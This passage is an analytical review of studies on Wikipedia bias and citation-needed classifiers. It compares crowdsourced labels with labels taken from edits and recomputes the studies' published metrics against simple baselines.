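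A comparison of crowdsourced labels with edit labels would count biased sentences that editors have not reached yet as a change in the labelling rule. The measured change would therefore combine real differences in standards with gaps in the editing record. Separating the two would require experienced editors to judge the same sentences directly.

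## A biased-language classifier tested on one article's revisions

In *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, Hube and Fetahu (2019) trained a neural network on crowdsourced labels to detect biased wording in Wikipedia. They then ran it on sentences from the revision history of one article, "Abortion". The network did better than chance, but its F1 scores were about the same as those of a program that calls every sentence biased. They concluded that the network was robust and generalised well to text very unlike its training data, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

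### From POV comments to crowdsourced labels

Hube and Fetahu searched the full history of English Wikipedia for revisions whose comments mention POV, and found 1,226,959. They compared each one with the previous version and kept only those in which the editor had changed a single sentence, because otherwise they could not tell which change the comment was about. This left 280,538 sentences, of which editors had reworded 150,359, deleted 129,578 and moved 601 to another section. They matched sentences by similarity, so some of the "deleted" ones may have been heavily rewritten instead.

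A POV comment is weak evidence that a sentence is badly worded. Some editors complained that a passage was irrelevant or repeated a point made elsewhere, and one asked what was POV about the article. Even a clear complaint is only one editor's opinion. Hube and Fetahu therefore paid workers on the platform Figure Eight 1.6 US cents per judgment to label 5,000 of the sentences, chosen at random.

Workers saw each sentence without its article and had to assume that it stated a fact. They could answer that the wording was neutral, that it was biased and they could think of a more neutral wording, or "I don't know". This design directs attention to tone and away from due weight. Three workers judged each sentence, and each worker had to answer at least 70% of the test questions correctly.

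The workers agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.124. Hube and Fetahu had expected this because the task is subjective. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a study of crowdsourced labelling, cites a distinction between two sources of subjectivity: workers may hold different opinions, or the items and instructions may be ambiguous. A low alpha does not show which of these caused the disagreement.

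Hube and Fetahu then removed the sentences labelled "I don't know" and those with a confidence score below 0.6. The platform based that score on how much the workers agreed and how many test questions each had passed (Hube and Fetahu, 2018, *Detecting Biased Statements in Wikipedia*). A two-to-one vote gives about 0.67 before any adjustment for test questions, so most split votes would have passed. The filter removed only 48 sentences, leaving 1,843 biased and 3,109 neutral sentences, 4,952 in total.

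Hube and Fetahu do not estimate how unreliable these labels are, but the published alpha allows a rough estimate. If about 40% of individual verdicts were "biased", two verdicts drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. An alpha of 0.124 then means that two workers judging the same sentence differed 0.48 × (1 − 0.124) = 42% of the time. If each sentence has a right answer and workers err independently and equally often on both classes, they would disagree that often if each was wrong 30% of the time. Three such workers would split two to one on 63% of the sentences, and their majority would be wrong on 22%. A second group of three would give the same label as the first on only 66% of the sentences, and a perfect classifier would match the labels on 78%.

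Wessel, Horych and colleagues (2023) later reused these labels in *Introducing MBIB*, which combines 22 datasets, selected from 115 candidates, into a benchmark for detecting media bias.

### Three sets of neutral sentences

Hube and Fetahu built three datasets from the labels. All three contain the same 1,843 biased sentences and differ only in their neutral ones.

- **CW-hard** uses the 3,109 sentences that crowdworkers called neutral. Editors had changed every one of them in a revision with a POV comment, so many may have other faults, such as a one-sided choice of facts.
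- **Featured** uses 1,843 sentences sampled from Featured Articles, which have passed Wikipedia's strictest quality review.
- **Type-balanced** also uses 1,843 sentences from Featured Articles, but the mix of article types resembles that of CW-hard.

The third set exists because the first two cover different subjects. CW-hard has many articles about places and settlements, while Featured has many about software, video games and music. A classifier trained on Featured could therefore get some answers right by distinguishing articles about towns from articles about video games.

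Matching the article types reduces that problem, but a classifier could still score well on either Featured-based set by recognising rough writing, whether or not it is slanted. In both sets, the biased sentences come from disputed passages of any age and quality, and the neutral ones come from polished articles. This shortcut would not work on CW-hard, because both of its classes come from disputed passages.

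### The network

Earlier classifiers relied on hand-made features, such as whether a sentence contains a word from a list of loaded terms. Hube and Fetahu objected that the same word can be slanted in one sentence and neutral in another. "Murder" is slanted when it describes abortion but neutral in "In 2008 he was convicted of murder." They wanted a model that takes the surrounding words into account.

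Their network first turns each word into an embedding, a list of 100 numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. It adds a second embedding for the word's category in Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts words into 75 categories such as negative emotion. A recurrent network then reads the sentence one word at a time. After word t, its state h_t numerically summarizes the sentence so far, and adjustable gates determine how much of the previous state to keep.

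A plain recurrent network classifies the sentence from its last state, which may have lost information from the beginning of a long sentence. Attention avoids this by using all of the states:

s = Σ α_t · h_t, with α_t = exp(u_t · c) / Σ exp(u_j · c).

Here u_t is a transformed copy of h_t, and c is a vector learned in training. The weights α_t add up to 1 and are larger for words that help classify the sentence. A final step turns s into a probability that the sentence is biased.

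Hube and Fetahu trained 11 versions on 70% of each dataset, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%. They chose the version described here for the Abortion test because its F1 varied least across the three datasets. On Type-balanced its F1 was 0.800, compared with 0.708 for a classifier using the hand-made features from their 2018 paper. Their abstract highlights a precision of 0.917, but another version achieved that on Featured, where the chosen version's precision was 0.809.

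### The test on the Abortion article

Wikipedia includes abortion on its list of controversial issues. Hube and Fetahu took the revisions of its abortion article that mention POV and extracted the 10,243 sentences that editors had deleted or modified. This time they included revisions with more than one change, so the collection also contained sentences that editors had removed as irrelevant, unsourced or vandalism. Crowdworkers labeled a random sample of 100 sentences in much the same way as before, calling 52 biased and 48 neutral.

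| Training set | Accuracy on own test data | Accuracy on Abortion | F1 on own test data | F1 on Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-balanced | 0.808 | 0.638 | 0.800 | 0.675 |
| Featured | 0.800 | 0.678 | 0.809 | 0.702 |
| CW-hard | 0.688 | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.662 |

Hube and Fetahu describe the first two F1 scores on the article as stable and conclude that the classifiers "generalize well" to sentences very different from the training data. They add that the method could detect biased language reasonably well in a real setting with large amounts of messy text.

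### What the scores are worth

None of the calculations that follow are Hube and Fetahu's own, but all of them use their published figures.

With 52 biased sentences in 100, a baseline that labels every sentence as biased has an F1 of 2 × 0.52 / 1.52 = 0.68. Two of the three classifiers scored slightly below this on the article, and the third scored 0.02 above it. The F1 scores are therefore no evidence that the classifiers could tell biased sentences from neutral ones.

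Accuracy gives some evidence. The always-positive baseline would be right on 52% of the sample, and the three classifiers were right on 64% to 68%. With only 100 sentences, each accuracy is uncertain by about nine points in either direction. The usual formula for confidence intervals relies on the central limit theorem and assumes a large number of independent items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that tests of language models rarely meet this condition, and that the theorem does not apply to F-scores because they are not simple averages. The Wilson interval, which works better on small samples, gives 54–73% for the classifier trained on Type-balanced, 58–76% for Featured and 55–73% for CW-hard. All three intervals lie above 52%, though the first only just. The true intervals may be wider, because editors often fight over the same sentence for years and several of the 100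 sentences could therefore be versions of one another.

The sample is too small to rank the classifiers, since the best and worst differ by about four correct answers. All three judged the same sentences, so a paired comparison would normally be more sensitive than comparing intervals. But even if the best and worst classifiers disagreed on only four sentences and the best was right on all of them, two equally good classifiers would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight.

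The published figures also do not correspond to whole numbers of sentences. With 100 sentences, every accuracy should be a whole percentage, but 0.638, 0.678 and 0.645 are not. Two of the classifiers have a published recall of 0.757, but finding 39 of the 52 biased sentences gives 0.750 and finding 40 gives 0.769. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 50% of the sentences were biased. The always-positive baseline would then have an F1 score of 0.67, which is still within 0.04 of all three classifiers' scores. Hube and Fetahu do not explain the discrepancy, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

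A similar check on CW-hard's own test data gives a base rate of about 52% biased, compared with 37% in the full set. At 52%, the baseline F1 is 0.69, so the classifier, at 0.705, was barely above the baseline even before it was applied to new text.

### Where the accuracy went

Accuracy fell by 17 points for the classifier trained on Type-balanced, by 12 for Featured and by 4 for CW-hard. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the first two drops, but the third is well within it.

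The published scores also allow a calculation of each classifier's false-positive rate.

| Training set | Recall on own test data | Recall on Abortion | False-positive rate on own test data | False-positive rate on Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-balanced | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Featured | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| CW-hard | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Recall hardly changed. The drop in performance came almost entirely from false alarms, which more than doubled for the classifier trained on Type-balanced. F1 doesn't show much of this drop because it ignores true negatives.

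A likely reason is the source of the neutral sentences. Two of the classifiers had been trained on neutral sentences from Featured Articles, but those in the Abortion sample were ones that editors had deleted or rewritten during a dispute. If the classifiers had partly learned to tell disputed passages from polished ones, they would flag many of these sentences regardless of their wording. The classifier trained on CW-hard had been trained on neutral sentences of this kind, and its false-positive rate rose the least. On this reading, the scores of about 0.80 on the two Featured-based sets overstated how well the classifiers could recognise bias.

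These false alarms would reduce precision more if biased sentences were rarer. The classifier trained on Featured had the highest accuracy on the article, but its precision would be 17% if only 10% of sentences were biased and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

### New text, but the same kind of judges

The Abortion test mainly examined one of the three differences between crowdsourced sets and editing histories, the difference in text. The base rate stayed near one half, with biased sentences making up about 50% of the classifiers' own test data and 52% of the sample. The sample's base rate was this high only because the sample had been filtered. It included no sentences that editors had left alone, and every sentence came from a revision with a POV comment. The test therefore omitted the ordinary text that makes up most of an article.

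Crowdworkers labelled both the training data and the test data, under similar instructions, so a classifier that had learned their habits would be counted as correct on both. The test therefore could not show whether the classifiers agree with Wikipedia's editors, a question that other researchers later examined with the same dataset. Different groups of judges can disagree even on simpler tasks. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* cites an experiment in which 39 crowdworkers and 72 scholars rated how closely pairs of concepts were related, and the two groups' ratings differed significantly.

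Hube and Fetahu had reason to prefer the crowd's labels to the editors' POV comments. Editors had acted on all 100 sentences, so using their comments as labels would have marked every sentence as biased, including the vandalism. Crowdworkers rejected that label for 48 of the 100 sentences and for 63% of the 4,952 training sentences. Some of these rejections correct for comments that had nothing to do with wording. In others, an editor who knew the topic may have seen a slant that a worker reading one sentence missed. The workers agreed too little (alpha of 0.124) for their labels to distinguish these cases.

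Abortion is also a topic on which workers' own opinions may affect their labels. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, proposed an experiment to measure this with almost the same task. They expected workers to label a sentence neutral more often if it matched their own opinion. For example, a worker who wants abortion to be illegal might see nothing slanted in a sentence that calls it murder. Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, report that a later study by Hube and colleagues found this tendency.

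The size of the effect is uncertain. Gemalmaz and Yin asked 110 American workers to sort 12 statements about gun control into fact and opinion. Over all 12 statements, the correlation between a worker's politics and the direction of the worker's mistakes was weak and not statistically significant (−0.086, p = 0.37), though it was stronger in some narrower analyses. In the Abortion sample, a worker's politics could have decided the label whenever the other two workers disagreed. Hube and Fetahu do not report how much the workers agreed on those 100 sentences.

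### An earlier test on less filtered text

In 2018, Hube and Fetahu had already tried applying a classifier to Wikipedia's revisions, with a different kind of sample. They trained it on sentences from Conservapedia, an encyclopedia written from a conservative American standpoint, where they expected to find more biased sentences. Crowdworkers labelled 1,000 sentences, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (another chance-corrected measure), was 0.35. After filtering, 685 sentences remained, 47% of them biased. The classifier combined a list of 9,742 loaded words with other hand-made features. On Conservapedia, its precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.66.

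Hube and Fetahu then sampled 1,000 revisions of Wikipedia articles with the same titles as the Conservapedia articles, without requiring a POV comment, and extracted 8,302 sentences. The classifier flagged 36% of them as biased. They kept only classifications with a confidence above 0.8, nearly 4% of the sentences, and checked 100 of these by hand. They judged 66 to be biased and again concluded that the classifier generalised well.

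This sample is closer to real use than the one from the Abortion article, because it includes sentences that nobody had complained about. A precision of 0.66 is also a stronger result here, since biased sentences are probably much rarer in such text than in a set built to be half biased. But comparing it with the 0.74 on Conservapedia makes the classifier look better than it should. The Wikipedia figure covers only the classifier's most confident predictions, while the Conservapedia figure covers all of them, and precision usually rises with confidence. Hube and Fetahu did not check any unflagged sentences, so the classifier's recall on Wikipedia is unknown. They also judged the flagged sentences themselves, knowing that the classifier had flagged them all.

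### The case for robustness

The strength of Hube and Fetahu's claim depends on how much credit the classifiers deserve for working at all on such material. The Abortion article is a hard test because its sentences all concern one bitterly disputed subject, while the training sentences covered the whole encyclopedia, and many had been deleted for reasons unrelated to wording. All three classifiers still beat the majority rate and found about the same share of the biased sentences as on their own test data.

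Label errors may also have lowered the classifiers' measured accuracy. If the majority of three workers is wrong on 22% of sentences, as estimated from the alpha, and the classifiers' errors are independent of the workers', the measured accuracies of 0.64 to 0.68 correspond to true accuracies of about 0.74 to 0.81. The same correction raises the score on CW-hard's own test data from 0.69 to about 0.83. However, independence is doubtful for classifiers trained on crowdsourced labels, so the corrected figures may be too high.

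The classifier trained on CW-hard provides the best evidence of robustness. Its training data most resembled the target, and it lost only 4 points of accuracy, a change that could easily be chance. But its accuracy was low to begin with, at 0.69. Hube and Fetahu also did not train a classifier on sentences from the Abortion article, so it is unknown whether training on the article itself would have improved accuracy.

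## Replacing crowd labels with labels taken from edits

The Abortion test did not show whether the classifiers agreed with Wikipedia's editors. Asthana, Tobar Thommel and colleagues tested this with the same dataset in *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia* (2021). They wrote rules that infer from an edit what was wrong with the old sentence, trained the same kind of network on these edit labels, and compared it with the crowd-trained network on both kinds of label. They concluded that editors' behaviour provides better labels than crowdworkers do. Their figures support this for predicting what editors will change, but on the crowdworkers' labels the edit-trained classifier was no better on one test set and clearly worse on another.

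### Rules that turn an edit into a label

The purpose of an edit is often easier to recognise than the fault in a sentence. If an editor adds a reference to a sentence, for example, the old version presumably needed one. Asthana and colleagues wrote one rule for each of three purposes. When an edit matches a rule, the old version of the sentence becomes a positive example.

| Label | What the edit must look like |
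|---|---|
| Needs a citation | The editor inserted a reference |
| Has a point-of-view problem | The changes fall within one paragraph, the comment contains "POV" or "pointy", and the editor added or removed no references, links or templates |
| Needs clarification | The editor inserted at most 10 words and deleted at most 5, and added or removed no references, links or templates |

Only the point-of-view rule uses the editor's comment. One clarification edit to the article on Tourette syndrome changed "it is believed to involve" to "Tourette's is believed to involve", and the old sentence became an example of unclear writing.

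The negative examples for all three labels are sentences from Featured Articles, on the assumption that strict review leaves few faulty sentences in them. After discarding edits that other editors soon reverted, the researchers had 185,000 examples for point of view, half of them positive, compared with 4,952 sentences in Hube and Fetahu's crowdsourced set.

Other rules would extract a different set from the same history. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) collected 423,823 revisions that editors had justified by the neutrality policy and reduced them to 181,496 pairs of old and new sentences. It discarded edits that changed more than half of the words or fewer than four characters, and edits that corrected spelling or added references. Both projects kept mostly small changes of wording, and Asthana and colleagues also left out cases where an editor removed a whole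 slanted paragraph. Edit labels made this way therefore mainly cover tone, like the crowdsourced labels.

### Nine editors check the rules

To check the rules, Asthana and colleagues recruited nine editors from the page where the community discusses Featured Article candidates. The editors had about ten years of editing experience on average. They saw the old and new text of each change, without the original editor's comment, and ticked every purpose that applied. Each editor judged 130 changes on average in a session of up to an hour. The results cover 434 changes, each judged by at least three editors. The researchers counted a purpose as correct for a change if any one of those editors ticked it.

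| Purpose | Changes with this purpose, by the editors | Changes with this purpose, by the rule | Rule's precision | Rule's recall | Editors' agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 24% | 12% | 94% | 49% | 0.59 |
| Point of view | 41% | 10% | 70% | 17% | 0.02 |
| Clarification | 75% | 18% | 73% | 17% | 0.17 |

The researchers accepted the low recall because Wikipedia has more than a billion edits. Negative examples come from Featured Articles, so edits that the rules miss do not become negatives. But a rule that finds 17% of point-of-view edits may find an unrepresentative sample, and a classifier trained on it would learn little about the rest.

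The precision figures should be compared with a random baseline, because the editors ticked some purposes very often. Changes picked at random would have had a precision of 24% for citations, 41% for point of view and 75% for clarification. Against these baselines, the citation rule is very good and the point-of-view rule is useful, but the clarification rule, at 73%, is no better than chance.

On point of view, the editors' agreement was close to chance. If three editors each ticked the box at random for 16% of changes, at least one of them would tick it for 41% of changes, which is the share in the study. The ticks were not entirely random, since the editors were more likely to mark changes that the rule had picked. If the ticks were independent, any one editor would have marked about a third of the rule's point-of-view changes and about 15% of the rest.

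Several factors could explain the low agreement. Three editors said some changes required knowledge of the topic. The editors also worked fast and could not see the comments, which often state the reason for an edit. Asthana and colleagues add that the policy is open to interpretation, for example on whether to call a conflict an "annexation" or a "liberation". The crowdworkers' alpha of 0.124 was higher, but the two figures are hard to compare because the crowdworkers judged the wording of a sentence and the editors judged the purpose of a change.

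### Crowd-trained and edit-trained classifiers

For the point-of-view comparison, Asthana and colleagues used the version of Hube and Fetahu's network that takes words and their parts of speech as input. They tested it on a held-out part of their own edit-labelled data and on Hube and Fetahu's Featured and CW-hard sets. The neutral sentences in CW-hard are ones that editors had changed but crowdworkers found neutral. The last two columns below are computed from the published precision and recall and assume an even split of biased and neutral sentences, except in the last row.

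| Test set | Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit labels | Crowd | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Edit labels | Edits | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Featured | Crowd | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Featured | Edits | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| CW-hard | Crowd | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
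| CW-hard | Edits | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The two F1 scores on CW-hard come from different base rates. The edit-trained classifier's published precision of 0.42 and recall of 0.85 fit the full set of 1,843 biased and 3,109 neutral sentences. On that set it finds 1,567 biased sentences and flags 3,730 in all, so 2,163 of the neutral sentences, or 70%, are false alarms. The same precision and recall are impossible on a balanced set. With 100 biased and 100 neutral sentences, the classifier would find 85 biased sentences and flag 202 in all, which would require 117 false alarms from only 100 neutral sentences.

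The published F1 scores are 0.67 for the crowd-trained classifier and 0.56 for the edit-trained one, but their test sets had different shares of biased sentences, about half for the first and 37% for the second. On a balanced set, the edit-trained classifier would find 85 of 100 biased sentences and wrongly flag 70 of 100 neutral ones. Its precision would be 0.55 and its F1 0.67, the same F1 as the crowd-trained classifier and as a rule that flags everything. The crowd-trained classifier is still better on CW-hard, with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 against 0.58, but the difference between the published F1 scores does not measure by how much. If both test sets were 37% biased, the F1 scores would be about 0.62 and 0.56, against 0.54 for flagging everything.

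On the Featured set, the edit-trained classifier has a higher F1, 0.82 against 0.79, but the same balanced accuracy. It finds more of the biased sentences but also raises more false alarms. It is clearly ahead only on edit labels, by 9 points of balanced accuracy and 11 points of F1. The paper claims a 22% improvement in F1 for point of view, but the 22-point rise in its table is in the area under the ROC curve, from 0.70 to 0.92.

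The edit-trained classifier's recall was 0.85 or 0.86 on every test. Its false-positive rate was 0.20 to 0.23 where the neutral sentences came from Featured Articles, and 0.70 on CW-hard. The neutral sentences in CW-hard came from edits with a POV comment that changed a single sentence, so many of them would count as biased under the point-of-view rule. Much of that 70% is therefore correct by the editors' standard, and this difference between the editors' and crowdworkers' standards is labelling shift. The two standards still overlap, because the classifier flagged 85% of the sentences that crowdworkers called biased and only 70% of those they called neutral.

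The edit-trained classifier also did better for a reason unrelated to the quality of its labels. It learned from 74,000 biased sentences, while the crowd-trained one learned from 1,290. Training a network on only 1,290 edit labels would have separated the effects of label source and quantity, but the paper reports no such test. The difference in quantity weakens the claim that each edit label carries a better signal than each crowdsourced one. It matters less to a developer, who can collect many edit labels at almost no cost.

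### Citations: a second test of the same idea

Before edit labels existed for this task, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Citation Needed*, trained a classifier to predict which sentences need a citation. They took their labels from Featured Articles, using sentences with a citation as positive examples and sentences from paragraphs without any citation as negative ones. They trained on half of 20,000 such sentences and tested on the other half, reaching an F1 of 0.90. Individual editors, who judged Featured Article sentences with the citations hidden, averaged an F1 of 0.77 because they asked for too many citations.

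The classifier owed part of its 0.90 score to learning that editors usually leave citations out of a Wikipedia article's opening section, which summarises the rest, and put them in the body. In the Featured Articles, being in the opening section had a correlation of −0.62 with needing a citation, while the strongest single word had a correlation of 0.11. In articles with "citation needed" tags, the section was almost no help in predicting this. Redi and colleagues found that the classifier still did reasonably well on other Wikipedia articles but failed on transcripts of political debates, where it labelled most sentences as not needing a check.

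Asthana and colleagues trained the same kind of network separately on Featured Article labels and on their own edit labels. They tested both versions on edit labels and on about 300,000 sentences from articles containing "citation needed" tags. In the larger set, a sentence with a tag or a citation counted as positive, and a sentence in a paragraph with neither counted as negative. All the test sets had almost equal numbers of positives and negatives. The balanced accuracies are again computed from the published figures.

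| Test set | Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit labels | Featured Articles | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Edit labels | Edits | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Articles with tags | Featured Articles | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Articles with tags | Edits | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Flagging every sentence would give an F1 of about 0.67 on both sets, so only the edit-trained classifier tested on edit labels beats that baseline, and only by 0.02. On the articles with tags, the edit-trained classifier has a higher F1 because it flags more sentences, but a lower balanced accuracy. Asthana and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that edit labels generalise better, which holds for F1 but not for telling the two classes apart.

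They suggest that the Featured-trained network learned irrelevant patterns such as sentence length. Most sentences in Featured Articles have 20 to 40 words, and most in low-quality articles have 10 to 30. Length could also be a clue within Featured Articles. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later English dataset drawn from these articles, sentences that needed a citation averaged 23.4 words and the others 20.1.

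A network that had learned "short sentences need no citation" would do badly on the edit labels, where the positive sentences come from ordinary articles and tend to be shorter than the negative ones, which come from Featured Articles. This could explain a balanced accuracy of 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The edit-trained network could learn the opposite rule, that short sentences need work. That rule would succeed on its own test data but fail on the articles with tags, where both classes come from the same articles. The scores fit this account, but nobody has tested it by matching sentence lengths and retraining.

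### When a missing citation is not a negative example

The labels taken from a Featured Article also depend on how researchers treat an uncited sentence in a paragraph that has a citation elsewhere. Redi and colleagues left such sentences out. Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, counted them as not needing a citation. Quaremba and colleagues counted them as needing one, because a citation often covers the neighbouring sentences.

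This choice greatly affects the data. In English Featured Articles, Baigutanova and colleagues found 511,614 sentences that needed no citation, 43% of the total. Quaremba and colleagues found 20,824, or 2%, though they also left out the opening sections, where uncited sentences are common. When Baigutanova and colleagues retested the 2019 classifier on their English sentences, it had a precision of 0.65, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.49. It had originally scored 0.90 on the same class of article, and the change in the labelling rule is one likely reason for the fall.

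In ordinary articles, a missing citation is an even weaker sign that none is needed. Quaremba and colleagues trained a language model on Featured Article labels and tested it on about 100 sentences from random English articles, half of them labelled as not needing a citation. Its accuracy was 62.6%. The researchers then corrected the labels by hand and found that 85 sentences needed a citation and 14 did not, so about 70% of the original "no citation needed" labels were wrong. On the corrected labels, accuracy rose to 86.9%, close to the 89.7% the model reached on Featured Articles, and the researchers concluded that it generalised well.

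The corrected score is weak evidence for that conclusion. Labeling all 99 sentences "citation needed" would have been right 85 times, and the model was right 86 times. In Italian, Norwegian and Azerbaijani, the model scored 70%, 68% and 65%, while flagging everything would have scored about 89%, 92% and 98%. The correction does show how far the original labels misrepresented what articles need.

The same problem probably affected the test on articles with tags. If 70% of the sentences labeled negative actually needed a citation, a perfect classifier would appear to raise false alarms on 70% of them, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and an F1 of about 0.74. The observed balanced accuracies of 0.55 and 0.59 are poor, but even a perfect classifier may not score much higher on such labels.

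Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, treated uncited sentences as unlabelled instead of negative. Their method first trains a classifier to predict whether a sentence has a citation. Its average score on sentences that do have one estimates c, the share of citation-worthy sentences that editors have cited. For an uncited sentence with a score of p, the probability that it needs a citation is then

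w = (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p).

With invented values of c = 0.8 and p = 0.7, w is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A second classifier then trains on that sentence twice, once as a positive example with a weight of 0.58 and once as a negative example with a weight of 0.42. Wright and Augenstein also converted the sentences most likely to be positive into ordinary positive examples.

Wright and Augenstein trained on Featured Articles and tested on sentences with "citation needed" tags. The 2019 classifier had an F1 of 0.73 when they reran it. BERT, a newer language model, reached 0.810 with ordinary labels, 0.814 with the weights and 0.818 with the relabelling as well. Most of the gain came from the better model. The correction added at most 0.008, which is less than the standard deviation between training runs (at least 0.010). The method also assumes that the cited sentences are a random sample of those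 that need a citation. Wright and Augenstein argue that this roughly holds when many people's judgments are combined. It is doubtful on Wikipedia, because editors pay far more attention to some articles and some kinds of claim than to others.

### The case against crowd labels

Asthana and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two kinds of label to crowdworkers' ignorance of Wikipedia's policies. One of the researchers, who edits Wikipedia and had studied its editors for about a decade, reread five CW-hard sentences that the crowd had called neutral and found point-of-view problems in four. One called a band "the biggest sale out in rock history". Another stated that a family had been "questionably granted" lands, which he thought needed a citation and more neutral phrasing.

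With only five sentences, the true share of mislabelled sentences could be anywhere from 38% to 96%, and the rater knew that the crowd had called them all neutral. Several of his verdicts depended on whether a source supported the claim, and he accepted the fifth sentence only on the assumption that one did. The edit-trained classifier cannot learn this part of the editors' standard, because the researchers strip references from the text before training and their point-of-view rule excludes edits that add a reference.

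Crowdworkers were told to assume that each sentence stated a fact, so a worker who followed the instructions would not object that a claim lacked a source. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the question the workers answered, and better-informed workers might have given the same answers. The instructions do not justify the label for the sentence about the band, because its slant is obvious without any knowledge of policy.

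*Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022) gives better evidence that expertise matters. Experts and crowdworkers labelled 1,700 sentences from news articles for bias. Agreement was 0.39 among the experts and 0.21 among the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers called 60% of the sentences biased and the experts 44%. On Wikipedia, by contrast, crowdworkers were more reluctant than editors to call sentences biased, rejecting 63% of those that editors had changed. Inexperience therefore does not shift labels in a consistent direction, so a developer cannot correct for it by raising or lowering a threshold.

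Crowdworkers can do well if researchers give them only the part of a task that needs no knowledge of policy. Redi and colleagues told workers that a sentence had a citation and asked why, rather than asking whether it needed one. They offered eight reasons, such as "statistics" or "direct quotation". On 166 sentences, the workers agreed with one another 63% of the time. The researchers put chance agreement at one in eight, but it must be higher, since a few reasons account for most sentences. The workers also mostly agreed with editors on four of the five most common reasons. Many of the remaining disagreements concerned sentences with two kinds of claim, such as a historical fact inside a quotation.

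### The case against edit labels

The nine editors' low agreement suggests that edit labels for point of view are noisy too. Some sentences labelled as biased also show no obvious slant. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the "biased" sentences that language models struggled to recognise generally had no openly subjective adjective. One stated only that a bill protects Americans from discrimination based on their genetic information.

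The edit-trained classifier had an advantage on the test with edit labels, which is a greater concern than noise in its training labels, because a network can learn the common pattern if it has enough examples. The same rule chose the positive sentences for its training and for the test, so the classifier could benefit from any quirk of that rule, such as a preference for short edits in ordinary articles. The Featured Article negatives gave it less of an advantage over the crowd-trained classifier, which had also learned from such negatives, but they made the test easier for both.

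The clarification results suggest that such a test can be easy. By the nine editors' judgment, the rule for finding unclear sentences did no better than picking edited sentences at random, yet a classifier trained on its output reached an F1 of 0.75 and an area under the curve of 0.83 on held-out data from the same rule. The classifier may have learned something about clarity that did not show in the editors' judgments because their standard was lenient. A simpler explanation is that it learned to tell sentences in ordinary articles from those in Featured Articles. If so, some of the F1 of 0.83 on point of view has the same cause. The balanced accuracy of 0.58 on CW-hard, where both classes come from edited passages, is then a better guide to how well the classifier recognises wording that people would call biased.

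A classifier meant to predict which sentences editors will change should be judged on edits, not on a crowd's opinion of those sentences. Asthana and colleagues describe their classifier as a record of how editors apply the policy in practice, which can differ from the policy as written. Labels taken from edits can also keep up with changes in practice, since new edits supply new examples at no cost, whereas a crowdsourced set becomes outdated unless someone pays to update it.

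Neither set of labels establishes what the policy requires of a given sentence. A panel of experienced editors with access to the whole article and its sources would judge better, but the agreement of 0.02 suggests that counting their separate votes would not be enough. Redi and colleagues attribute the gap between individual editors and Featured Articles partly to the repeated revision and discussion among several editors that produce such articles. Editors building a reference set for neutrality might likewise need to discuss disputed sentences before agreeing on a label.

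## Models trained on purpose-made text and tested on revisions and editing tasks

The sentences in the experiments so far existed before anyone put them in a dataset, and even then a citation classifier may have used sentence length as a clue. Classifiers are more likely to rely on such clues when people or programs write the text for the dataset, as in the inference datasets where negations helped predict the label "contradiction". Researchers call a feature a dataset artefact if it correlates with a label only because of how the dataset's makers produced the text. A classifier that relies on an artefact does well on test data made in the same way but may fail on text from an editing history, where the artefact is missing.

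Researchers have tested this on two tasks that use Wikipedia's text: checking claims against evidence, and telling machine-written passages from human ones.

### How the wording of a claim gives away its label

Fact verification means deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to settle it. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built FEVER, a widely used training set of 185,445 claims, with a team of 50 trained annotators. A writer turned a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia article into a short claim and then altered it, for example by negating it, swapping one person or place for another, or making it more general. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then labelled each claim and recorded the evidence for their verdict.

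In trials, most writers could think of no way to negate a claim except adding "not". The researchers gave more examples and made the software highlight claims containing "not", but the pattern persisted in the finished claims. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, counted phrases in those claims. Only 20% of the training claims are labelled "refuted", but they contain 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 90% of the occurrences of "yet to". A typical example is "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers".

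A classifier that never sees the evidence can exploit phrases that are more common in refuted claims than in supported ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set has 100 supported and 100 refuted claims, and that "did not" occurs in 40 of the refuted claims and 5 of the supported ones. A rule that labels claims with the phrase "refuted" and all others "supported" is right on 40 + 95 = 135 of the 200 claims, or 67.5%.

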